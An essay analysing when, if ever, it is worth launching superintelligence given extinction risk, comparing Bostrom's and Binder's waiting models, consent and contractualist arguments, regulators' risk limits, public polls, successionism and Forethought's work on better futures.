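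The reply is right about the simplest model, but the reader's objection also applies to the next model. If a 50 per cent risk falls by 5 per cent a year, the formula's best time to launch is when the risk reaches 32 per cent, although waiting a few more decades would bring it close to zero. Bostrom's later models account for the declining value of extra years, but none includes a penalty for unfairness or for ending humanity.

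Jan Kulveit objected that existing people want things the models leave out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. He argued that the surgery comparison ignores the patient's own preferences. Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final decision and still want to know how an operation affects their life expectancy. He thinks the person-affecting view deserves some weight among several moral views, though he would not defend it as correct. He also thinks it makes sense to work out separately what each view implies.

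Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, was harsher. He compared the paper's standpoint to someone not wanting to die but being indifferent to killing others, and called that "deeply sociopathic". He said earlier generations who reasoned this way would have staked humanity's survival on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they cared only about their current citizens than as if they counted every possible future person equally. Habryka agreed that people care less about future generations than about their own, but said this is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

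I think Habryka is right about what people value, but that doesn't make Bostrom's calculation useless. The comparison with sociopathy goes too far, because the models give equal weight to everyone alive.

Another reader calculated how a little concern for future generations would change the length of the wait. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would drop from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch from about 19 per cent to 6. The same sacrifice allows a delay of at least four years in every case in Bostrom's basic table, including those where he recommends launching at once.

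This criticism is stronger than the objections to the person-affecting view because it accepts nearly all of that view. The case for short waits applies only to people who would sacrifice almost nothing for anyone born later.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that many people would take the bet even for their own sake. He expects that most would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom published the calculation that favours haste and left the one about future generations for later. Bostrom admits in his introduction to the LessWrong version that the second calculation "might never get done".

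### Counting future generations

Bostrom took the impersonal view in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) and argued for a very different priority. As he now summarises the paper, even very long delays in technological development can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of losing humanity's future.

The scale of that future explains why. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years. A year's delay would then lose one billionth of the total, while each percentage point of extinction risk would lose ten million years on average. Cutting the risk from 20 to 10 per cent would be worth a wait of up to about 111 million years, compared with under five years for Bostrom's average person today.

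In a later paper, which Häggström quotes, Bostrom claimed that reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. This holds only if the future contains at least 10 million billion lives.

Nobody can wait for 111 million years in safety, however. A war or an engineered pandemic might destroy humanity first. Damon Binder's 2021 model weighs that background risk against the risk from AI. If other dangers cause extinction at a rate of *λ* a year, and launching superintelligence after *t* years carries a risk of *p*(*t*), humanity's chance of reaching the good future is

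e^(−*λt*) × (1 − *p*(*t*))

Waiting is better as long as the chance of a successful launch grows by a larger proportion each year than *λ*, and the best time to launch is when the two are equal. If *λ* is 0.1 per cent and the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting raises the chance of success from 80 to 82 per cent. That is a proportional increase of 2.5 per cent, or 25 times *λ*. The best time to launch is after 29 years, when the risk from AI is just under 1 per cent.

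Binder's rule doesn't support waiting forever. If the background risk never falls, humanity will eventually die out without superintelligence, so launching even a very dangerous system is better than never launching.

A government that cares mainly about its own survival might face a 1 per cent chance of destruction each year. By the same calculation, it would launch AI once the risk from it fell below about 9 per cent, long before humanity as a whole should want it to. Binder notes that publishing a safety technique could therefore increase the danger, if it lowered the risk enough to tempt such a government but not enough for everyone else.

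### Waiting in a growing economy

Houlden (2024) extends Jones's work to examine what a pause is worth when AI brings faster growth. A planner can pause before switching on an AI that would raise growth to 30 per cent a year and carry a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. During the pause, the economy still grows by 2 per cent a year, and safety work lowers the yearly risk the AI will carry once it is switched on.

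A six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.95 or 0.9 makes people worse off in most of the cases Houlden tried. It helps only when extra consumption keeps much of its value and either the planner gives a lot of weight to the future or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9 per cent. The largest gain is 3.27 per cent of the discounted value of the future, and typical losses are around 0.4 per cent.

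Houlden then let the planner choose the length of the pause. In the original results, the best choice was no pause in many cases and a pause of 5 or 13 years in some others. A 5-year pause lowers the yearly risk to 0.6 per cent, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27 per cent. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code, which had found local optima rather than the best pause overall. With the corrected code, the best pause is above zero in additional cases.

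An error of this kind can easily hide the value of waiting. A six-month pause for safety work may be worse than no pause, even if a ten-year pause would be better than none. A program that only checks whether a slightly longer pause is better will then stop at a pause length of zero. People debating a pause can make the same mistake if they judge a long pause by the results of a short one.

### Why the waits range from nothing to centuries

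Bostrom's basic model and Binder's are almost the same calculation. Bostrom uses a person's yearly chance of dying where Binder uses humanity's yearly chance of extinction. The table applies both models to a 20 per cent risk from AI.

| What a year's wait costs | Risk falls by 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's average person) | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
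| 0.9% (people alive today, with a more realistic death rate) | No wait | 10 years | 4 years |
| 0.1% (humanity, with a background risk of 1 in 1,000) | 79 years | 29 years | 7 years |
| 0.01% (humanity, with a background risk of 1 in 10,000) | 300 years | 51 years | 10 years |

Whether future people count matters most when safety work is slow. If it reduces the risk by 1 per cent a year, someone who counts only people alive today should launch immediately, while someone who also counts future people should wait for generations. At 50 per cent a year, both should wait between two and a half and ten years. People who disagree about the moral importance of future generations could therefore still agree on a two-year pause, if they expected researchers to use it well.

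Rough estimates of the background risk point to the lower half of the table for anyone who takes the impersonal view. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the specialists' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 6 per cent. Even if none of that risk came from AI, it would be only about 0.08 per cent a year. Bostrom adds in replies on LessWrong that a nuclear war or a pandemic that humanity survived could still be devastating for people alive today. Such dangers make waiting worse in the upper half of the table.

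Medical progress without superintelligence would reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom says that if people became confident of a 90 per cent cut in age-related decline within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. Some readers objected that he never estimates how likely such progress is. He replied that research on ageing has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

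There is much less evidence about how quickly safety work would lower the risk. Nobody has measured the rate, and the 10 per cent in these examples is illustrative. The rate also depends on what people do with the time. Houlden stresses that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless people also invest in safety research. If they don't, the yearly fall in risk could be zero, and then waiting would have no benefit in any row of the table.

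## Who may accept such a risk on everyone's behalf?

A planner could use these models to find the best launch date and still have no right to act on it. The models compare people's possible gains and losses, but they don't determine who may choose for eight billion people.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches an opening drawbridge and asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse, but the driver did ask them. Häggström points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has asked hardly any of the people whose lives his company's models might endanger.

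The jump is objectionable both because it is a bad bet and because the driver needs the passengers' permission to make it. If all the passengers would die unless they reached a hospital within minutes, the jump would be a good bet. But a driver who had time to ask them and jumped without asking would still wrong them, even if the car landed safely.

### Can eight billion people consent?

In medicine, informed consent gives each patient a veto. Häggström doubts that this can work for a technology that affects everyone, and cites a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If everyone had a veto, no large project could go ahead, and the technological progress that made societies rich would stop. But anyone without a veto would bear the risk without having given informed consent.

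Häggström concludes that AI companies need the collective consent of the population, which would require elections in which AI risk was the central issue and voters understood the subject. This consent would be weaker than a patient's, because the majority would be accepting a risk of death for the minority too. And if an American election authorised an American company, people in Nigeria or Brazil would face the same risk of extinction without a vote.

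### Jonas's rule

The philosopher Hans Jonas argues in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, that no benefit could justify such a risk. His essay *Technology and Responsibility* argues that modern technology has given human action a new kind of moral importance, for which traditional ethics has no precedent. According to *Technology Philosophy and Faith* in the Claremont Review of Books, he thought that our power to change the world was growing while our power to foresee the results was shrinking. He therefore concluded that nobody may ever gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole".

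Jonas allows a leader to stake a nation's existence to save it from destruction, but not to improve a life that is already tolerable, because people can live without the greatest good. On this view, Musk's age of abundance can't justify the risk, however great the abundance.

Jonas thinks that responsibility itself requires there to be people in the future who can bear it. He doesn't base the duty on the rights of future people, who don't yet exist to claim any. The word "essence" in his rule plausibly extends it to a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control of their lives.

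The word "ever" is too strong, because almost anything people do carries some tiny risk of catastrophe. Häggström's example is crossing a street, which could set off a chain of events like the one that followed a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914. So some level of risk above zero must be acceptable.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI their *Faust parameter*, and has put his own at 2 per cent. He argues that humanity faces many other threats and that AI might save us from them. Häggström doesn't give a figure for his own Faust parameter, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits.

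He also warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carries an independent 2 per cent risk of extinction, humanity is more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases (0.98^35 ≈ 0.49). *How reasonable is taking extinction risk* argues against accepting any such risk for the same reason, because people who are open to persuasion will be persuaded repeatedly.

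That argument supports a limit on the total risk better than it supports a limit of zero. If the total risk from 35 releases were capped at 2 per cent, each could carry a risk of about one in 1,700. The limit for each release could be higher if they all shared a single danger, because surviving the first would then be evidence that the others were safe.

### What could each person complain about?

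Jonas's rule protects humanity as a whole, while *contractualism*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, starts from individuals. Contractualism permits an action only if nobody could reasonably reject the principle behind it. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time and don't add them up, so a million headaches can never outweigh one death.

They disagree about how to measure a complaint when an action is risky. In an example from the philosopher Johann Frick, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying.

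On the *ex ante* view, we should judge the choice by each child's prospects beforehand. The second vaccine offers every child a better prospect, so no child has reason to reject it. The *ex post* view is concerned with what happens to people. About 1,000 children will probably die with the second vaccine, and each of them has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so on this view the first vaccine is the right choice.

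Both views have awkward results. If a genetic test told doctors which 1,000 children the second vaccine would fail, the ex ante view would forbid using it, although about the same number would die. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that this makes irrelevant information about identity morally important. The ex post view seems to forbid aviation and bridge building, since some people will die in accidents. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that contractualists should take the ex post view, because the ex ante view has consequences they would find very hard to accept.

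For AI, the ex ante view is permissive. On Bostrom's simplest assumptions, a launch with a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone raises a person's life expectancy from 40 years to 1,120, so nobody has a complaint if everyone gets the treatments. If only one person in a hundred gets them, and everybody knows in advance who it will be, that person gains 1,080 expected years and each of the others loses 8. The launch should still go ahead if the strongest single claim decides the matter. A contractualist can avoid this result by giving losses more weight than missed gains, but a lost year would have to count more than 135 times as much as a missed one.

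The ex post view doesn't clearly forbid the launch. Everyone alive dies if the launch fails, but without it, some people die of diseases that AI would have cured. Because contractualists don't add up complaints, the deaths of eight billion people give no stronger complaint than the death of one. Contractualism explains why each person's agreement matters, but not why extinction is worse than many separate deaths.

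A third version fits AI better. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that a chance of escaping harm should weaken a complaint only if the chance is objective, not if it merely reflects ignorance. Suppose a design is already either safe or fatal, and the developer puts the chance that it is fatal at 20 per cent only because they don't know which it is. If it is fatal, the people it would kill have no objective chance of survival. Their complaint therefore has full strength, and the developer can't weaken it by citing an 80 per cent chance of survival.

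Compensation can make ordinary risks easier to justify. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view fails to explain why society owes reasonable compensation to the victims of risky but useful practices. After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so a developer can't rely on it to justify that risk.

### When should people plan for the worst?

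Even defenders of maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, would apply it only under certain conditions.

In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner adapts conditions for using maximin from John Rawls's theory of justice. Decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities and must care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. The other options must have outcomes they could not accept, and they should consider only realistic outcomes.

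The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects broad precautionary principles but defends a narrow one for catastrophes. He would consider maximin when nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, provided the precaution doesn't cost too much or create comparable dangers.

AI meets some of these conditions. Nearly everyone finds extinction unacceptable, and the risk is realistic enough that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a 2023 statement about it. The probabilities are also hardly reliable, since estimates in the forecasting tournament ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent. But someone who trusts an estimate of 10 or 20 per cent can't also claim that the probability is unknown.

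The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. A healthy person in a rich country might care little about becoming richer, while a dying person cares a great deal about a cure. Today's path doesn't guarantee either of them a minimum. But a two-year delay gives up much less than a permanent ban and is less likely to create new dangers, so both principles support a delay more strongly than a ban.

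Uncertainty can also justify a milder rule than maximin. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* explains that people who can't settle on a probability may decide as if an unfavourable one were true. Someone who took the risk to be 37 per cent, near the top of the tournament's range, would need a good future worth about 1.6 times today's path to justify it. That rules out taking the risk for a modest improvement, but not for a future worth three times today's path.

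The standard objection to precaution is that it can forbid both acting and refraining. The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid a technology, it is also enough to forbid the precaution against it, because the precaution might lead to catastrophe too. For example, a ban on advanced AI could leave humanity without a defence against an engineered pandemic.

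Hopster reserves precaution for realistic threats when cost–benefit analysis gives no answer. This rules out far-fetched catastrophes on both sides, but pandemics and runaway AI are both realistic, so people again have to estimate, however roughly, which is more likely. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and denies that any single rule can capture what precaution means. It recommends looking at what people do in practice, such as the habits of navigators.

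### What risks have institutions accepted?

Some regulators have had to decide how much risk is acceptable. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of accidental death for people living near a plant, or about one in two million a year. Federal Aviation Administration guidance says that any failure that would destroy an airliner should have a chance of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

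Hubinger estimates the risk of extinction at over 10 per cent within a decade, or more than 1 per cent a year, which is over 20,000 times the nuclear goal. If a regulator applied the same rule to extinction and took the background risk to be one in 1,000 a year, AI could add only one in a million a year.

The nuclear and aviation limits apply to losses far smaller than the death of everyone, which would normally be a reason for a stricter limit on AI. But engineers understand nuclear and aviation hazards much better. An aircraft manufacturer can test parts until they break and learn from millions of flights. No AI company could show that its next system had only a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, even if that were true. A numerical limit would therefore work mainly by putting the burden of proof on the developer, which is what Häggström wants. Regulators tolerate so little risk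 from a reactor partly because there are other ways to generate electricity, so a technology that might prevent most deaths from disease could justify more risk.

Noetel (2026) makes a popular version of the comparison in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*. Commercial flights carry a one-in-30-million risk of death, and Noetel likens the forecasters' estimates for AI to five Dreamliners crashing every day. This analogy turns the risk into a steady daily toll, but the forecasters are estimating a small chance of a single catastrophe that kills a huge number of people at once.

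Statements about what regulators would tolerate also need a definition of the harm. In a three-round survey in late 2025, experts put the five-year chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 per cent for five of 24 kinds of AI risk, even with practical precautions. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that many risk frameworks would call that level "intolerable" and require action. Neil Thompson, director of MIT FutureTech, told UQ News (2026) that nuclear power and aviation would treat it the same way. However, the harms in the survey include financial damage and authoritarian takeover, so its figures aren't estimates of extinction risk.

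Only one accepted risk closely resembles the bet on AI. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, Manhattan Project physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Häggström quotes the end of a report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, who thought ignition very unlikely but further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. He compares this with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI found that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources, and also asked for more research.

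The report on ignition dates from 1946, after the test, so its last sentence doesn't show what the people in charge had read beforehand. They did have calculations showing that a fire in the air would lose energy faster than it gained it. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, would have stopped if the risk exceeded about three in a million. That figure rests on Buck's account, but it is tens of thousands of times lower than the risks some AI leaders mention.

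So the precedent gives little support to anyone who would accept a 10 per cent risk. A small group made a decision for the whole world without asking, but they had a physical theory to justify it, and nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligent system would behave.

### Who gains and who loses

A developer may accept more risk than the public would, even if both agree about the odds. Suppose the good future is worth 1.1 times today's path to an ordinary person but 3 times to the founder of an AI company, who would become very rich and powerful. The founder would then accept a risk of extinction of up to 67 per cent, and the ordinary person up to 9 per cent. At a 20 per cent risk, building is worth 2.4 times today's path to the founder and 0.88 times to everyone else.

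The founder would die in the catastrophe too, which is a real reason for restraint. But self-interest only makes the founder count their own death, and how much they count the other eight billion depends on their conscience. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an expert calls concentrated power perhaps the most stubborn risk of all, because the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

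Shareholders have even less reason for caution about disasters short of extinction, because they can't lose more than they invested. In September 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic's planned stock market listing could value it at $2 trillion. At the $10 million that economists typically assign to an American life, that equals 200,000 lives. If a company of that size had to pay for every death it caused, the first 200,000 deaths would wipe out the value of its shares, and any further deaths would cost shareholders nothing.

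Compulsory insurance could make companies pay for some of the larger disasters in advance. Neither insurance nor lawsuits would help with extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. A government that wants a developer to take that risk seriously has to act beforehand, for example by requiring a licence or fining companies for near misses.

Häggström lists several reasons besides greed why developers go ahead, including the belief that a rival would build the same thing anyway and a confident company culture of "we can handle it". He adds that explaining the decision does not excuse it. Even if every developer cared only about humanity, the ones who most underestimated the danger would be the most likely to build, so one company's mistake could put everyone at risk, however sensible the others were.

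### How much risk would the public accept?

A reader of Häggström's blog said he would accept a 1 per cent risk of extinction in exchange for a very long life, and would seriously consider a 20 per cent risk. Häggström replied that people should at least be "asked for permission before we set the world on fire".

Half of the 933 respondents to a survey by researchers in Australia would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, according to Noetel, one of the researchers. By Bostrom's simplest model, 20 extra years would justify a 33 per cent risk of death. Eighty per cent of respondents supported a ten-year delay that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and a majority supported delays of even 50 years.

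By the formula for waiting, that cut in risk justifies losing up to 4.5 per cent of the prize. Bostrom's average person would lose 22 per cent by waiting ten years, while humanity, with a background risk of one in 1,000 a year, would lose only 1 per cent. The respondents' answers therefore make sense if they care about future generations or strongly dislike gambling with everyone's lives, but not if they want only to live as long as possible.

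The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the survey's technical report to November 2025. The survey's questions concern "catastrophic" risk, which respondents may have understood as less than extinction. That would make their caution more striking. On the other hand, respondents give up nothing by supporting a delay in a survey, and people often find small probabilities hard to judge.

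American polls rarely put a number on the risk, and their results depend on the choices they offer:

| Poll, September 2026 | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, US adults | Stop developing powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", or slow down, among four options | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| Quinnipiac, US adults | Require independent safety standards, even if this slows AI development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
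| Public First, US, online | Pause more advanced systems, or continue because of the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Public First, US, online | Let the US fall behind other countries for the sake of safety, or accept risk to keep its lead | 43% fall behind, 37% accept risk |

The first two rows come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The others come from a poll for Politico, reported in Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but its figure for people who see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, 63 per cent, is close to the "about two-thirds" in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

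Far more people chose to halt AI when the only alternative was to continue than when they could also choose to slow it down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it. The public was more divided when safety meant falling behind other countries, but more people still chose safety.

Australians were less divided in a poll that asked them to weigh AI's benefits to society against its risks "on balance". The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 64 per cent thought the risks were greater, up from 52 per cent in 2024. Weighing benefits against risks can therefore favour caution as well as haste. The poll doesn't show how much risk of extinction anyone would accept, since respondents might have been thinking of job losses or deepfakes.

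These opinions may not be deeply held. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named it as one of their top two issues. A politician could reasonably conclude that voters want more caution, but not that they have chosen a particular limit. The polls also do not suggest that the public has authorised anyone to run a 10 or 20 per cent risk, and in the Quinnipiac poll 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

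### Nobody consented to the deaths from delay

Bostrom responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by saying that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". People with fatal illnesses have not agreed to wait for a cure, and a government that delays AI makes that choice for them. If a lack of consent were enough to forbid a policy, it would forbid delaying AI as well as rushing it.

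This argument is a good answer to anyone who demands consent from one side only, but it is weaker as a defence of going ahead. A developer who launches a fatal system kills people who would otherwise have lived, whereas a government that delays fails to save people from illnesses it didn't cause. Most people think killing needs a stronger justification than failing to save. For example, a surgeon may not risk a healthy bystander's life to treat a patient, even if the odds favour it.

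Bostrom's comparison with surgery weakens this reply, because everyone is mortal and so in some sense a patient. But a patient who accepts a dangerous operation risks only their own life. If the operation had a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone in town, the patient's consent would not be enough, even if the whole town had the same disease, because some of the neighbours might prefer to wait for a better surgeon.

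Those neighbours can't opt out, and the ones in a hurry can't go ahead alone. Since either side can get its way only by imposing on the other, the lack of consent doesn't favour either of them. It is a reason for the town to decide together instead of leaving the decision to the surgeon, who is paid for every operation.

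## What should be calculated instead of a single net figure?

A town deciding together about a dangerous operation would want to know what could go wrong, whether a precaution would make it safer, and what the other surgeons will do if this one declines. A single net figure, such as the 2.4 in the first example, leaves all of that out. A net figure for AI leaves out the same information, so it helps to consider the parts of the bet separately again.

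### Four kinds of catastrophe

"Extremely bad" can mean at least four futures. Extinction might leave no intelligent life on Earth. AI systems might kill everyone and then build a civilisation of their own. Humans might survive but permanently lose control. *Beyond Existential Risk* (Forethought, 2026) gives the example of an AI that conserves our species as we have conserved giant pandas. Or the future might contain so much lasting suffering that it is worse than no future at all.

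Suppose building AI has an 80 per cent chance of a good future and a 5 per cent chance of each of these four outcomes. Three people agree on these probabilities, and all three value today's path at 1, the good future at 3 and an empty world at 0.

| Outcome | Chance | Counts only human lives | Counts AI lives equally | Gives suffering the most weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 80% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
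| Extinction with nothing after it | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human extinction with AI successors | 5% | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Permanent loss of control | 5% | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Lasting suffering | 5% | −3 | −3 | −30 |
| Expected value of building | | 2.28 | 2.55 | 0.93 |

The first two people should build and the third should refuse, although all three would report the same 20 per cent chance of doom. If one percentage point moved from lasting suffering to empty extinction, the third person's chance of doom would still be 20 per cent, but their total would rise to 1.23 and they should build too.

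Forethought gives a reason to take seemingly extreme values such as −30 seriously. A utopia with ten times as many people doesn't seem nearly ten times better, but a hell with ten times as many victims does seem many times worse. If goodness has an upper limit near the value of an ordinary utopia and badness has no limit, then even a 1 in 10^22 chance of the largest possible hell could make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Pettigrew reached a similar conclusion by assuming caution about risk, which this argument doesn't need. Forethought doesn't recommend extinction, and treats the result as a problem for people who believe goodness has such a limit.

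### Would AI successors make up for the loss?

Some utilitarians argue that the usual case for delaying AI doesn't follow from their goal of the greatest total wellbeing, whatever species enjoys it. An asteroid that killed everyone would end civilisation, so preventing it could justify almost any delay. But an AI that killed everyone might carry on civilisation and fill the galaxy with happy digital minds. These utilitarians agree that the deaths of everyone alive today would be terrible, but they note that every generation dies and another takes its place. On this argument, anyone who would still accept an enormous delay to prevent an AI takeover must care about the human species for its own sake. If somebody will inherit the future either way, the interests of people alive today should decide whether to delay AI, and many of them would benefit from an earlier cure for ageing.

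Critics reply that AI successors might feel nothing, or might fill the galaxy with things of no value. Parents share genes and a culture with their children, so each generation can expect the next to care about much the same things, but nobody can yet expect that of an AI. The other side answers that AI systems learn from human writing and that commercial pressure will make them more like people. They say we have so little evidence either way that we should suspend judgement about whether humans or AIs would create the better future.

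Suspending judgement doesn't remove the utilitarian case for delay, however. Write *v* for the expected value of the AI successors' future, as a share of the value of a good human one. If a wait would cut the risk of takeover from 20 to 10 per cent, it is worth losing up to

1 − (0.8 + 0.2*v*)/(0.9 + 0.1*v*)

of the prize. With worthless successors, *v* is 0 and this is the 11 per cent found earlier. If *v* is 0.9, it is 1 per cent, which in a future of a billion years is still a delay of ten million years. Even if the successors' future fell short by only one part in a million, a utilitarian should accept a delay of about a century, leaving aside other dangers in the meantime. The argument against delay works only if *v* is almost exactly 1 or higher, and if it is higher, a utilitarian should want the AI to take over. So the advice depends on a number that nobody knows how to estimate.

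The argument shows that most people who fear being replaced care about something besides total wellbeing. I don't think that counts against them, since few people would approve of killing a family and moving a happier one into its house.

Defenders of the argument sometimes offer a choice between two futures. In one, everyone alive gets a century in utopia and then dies painlessly, and friendly aliens inherit the Earth. In the other, everyone has two years of misery and a painful death, and new humans replace them. Most people would probably choose the first, so they must care about more than the survival of the species. But they could care a great deal about survival and still not accept that much misery for it. We can't infer from this choice whether they would accept a delay of a few years to protect the species.

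These views matter more if the people building AI hold them. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) criticises *successionism*, the belief that AIs should replace humans. It quotes Rich Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, who was asked about AI causing human extinction and said that if humans were really holding the universe back, "I think it would be OK". Larry Page, Google's former chief executive, reportedly argued to Musk that AIs should replace humans. The researcher Andrew Critch estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI will be morally superior, and another 5 per cent because it will be fitter to survive. These are his own estimates, not survey results. If they are even roughly right, some people who say AI will probably go well are counting futures without humans as good ones.

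The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describe a compromise in which digital minds with a huge capacity for happiness get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. About 10^22 star systems are within reach, according to Forethought, so the human share would be more than 100 million star systems for every person alive today, though AI Frontiers compares it to a terrarium. Both sides could get nearly everything they want. AI Frontiers's better objection is that nobody can control the outcome so precisely. A utilitarian developer forced to choose between guaranteeing human survival and keeping open the chance of a universe full of bliss might well give up the guarantee.

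### How good is "extremely good"?

Good outcomes vary in value as much as bad ones do. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, living in peace and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. Most of us would consider that extremely good and want little more, but some utilitarians would consider it mediocre. By one rough estimate, a universe in which all energy was used to produce happy experiences would be worth 10^15 times as much as one with ten billion happy people around every star.

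Anyone who accepts that ratio should care more about the chance of the best future than about the chance of extinction. An ordinary happy civilisation and an empty universe would both be worth almost nothing compared with that future, so preventing extinction would matter only because extinction would rule out the best future.

There are several good replies to this. Many people find the idea of turning every star into blissful minds horrifying. The value of the future also needn't be all or nothing. A civilisation that spent half its resources on the utilitarian ideal would achieve half of it, and people with ordinary tastes might need only a few planets. And if every group tried to impose its own ideal on AI instead of cooperating to keep everyone alive, they might all lose.

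Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) defends a more moderate version. It multiplies the chance that humanity survives by how good the future will be if it does. Suppose the chance of survival is 80 per cent, and the futures in which we survive achieve on average 10 per cent of what was possible. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 of the best one. Removing every risk to survival would add 0.02. Making the futures in which we survive as good as possible would add 0.72, or 36 times as much.

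The result depends heavily on the 10 per cent figure. If a typical surviving future is a common-sense utopia that achieves 95 per cent of what was possible, removing the risk adds 0.19 and perfecting the future adds only 0.04. These figures also measure the size of each problem, and there may be no known way to reduce a large one.

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues against Bostrom's *Maxipok* rule, which says that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. The rule makes sense if nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to the best. Bostrom has suggested that they might be, because a good enough civilisation would keep improving until it approached the ideal. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator might discover what was right and not care, or might avoid finding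 out. Different groups might also divide up space, with some using their shares well and others badly, so that the future's overall value fell somewhere in between.

To allow for this, Forethought divides the value of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the value of the future if we do, and let *P*′ and *K*′ be the same quantities after the action. The action's value is

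(*P*′ − *P*) × *K* + *P*′ × (*K*′ − *K*)

Suppose a world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 per cent to 0, but would be authoritarian enough to make the future 5 per cent worse for ever. If the future is otherwise worth 1, removing the risk adds 0.01 to its expected value and the authoritarianism subtracts 0.05. Under Maxipok, the world government is the better choice, even though it makes the expected future worse.

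The same calculation can give the opposite result for AI. If an intrusive treaty cut the risk from 20 to 10 per cent and made the future 5 per cent worse, its value would be 0.1 − 0.045 = +0.055. The treaty would be worth having unless it made the future more than 11 per cent worse, which is also the limit for a delay that reduced the risk equally.

The best reply to Forethought is that a disappointing future can still be improved as long as humanity survives. We are also much more confident that extinction would be bad than we are about which institutions would be good in a million years. Forethought answers that survivors may not get the chance to improve things, because an AI that enforced a constitution could copy itself, check the copies against the original and keep the same laws in force indefinitely. Forethought thinks some lock-in of this kind is at least as likely this century as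 human extinction.

If Forethought is right about that, survival alone isn't enough, but the reply is still a reason to start with improvements that keep decisions open, since these don't require anyone to know what the best future looks like. Forethought suggests treaties that lapse unless governments renew them, and a temporary ban on claiming territory in space.

### What one percentage point is worth

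People who disagree about the overall balance can still agree about a particular precaution. Moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to the good future is worth 0.01 × (*U* − *E*), where *U* is the value of the good future and *E* is the value of extinction. If *U* is 3 and *E* is 0, the shift is worth 0.03, whatever the current level of risk.

| Risk of extinction | Value of building, compared with today's path | Value of cutting the risk by one point |
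|---|---|---|
| 5% | +1.85 | 0.03 |
| 20% | +1.40 | 0.03 |
| 60% | +0.20 | 0.03 |
| 80% | −0.40 | 0.03 |

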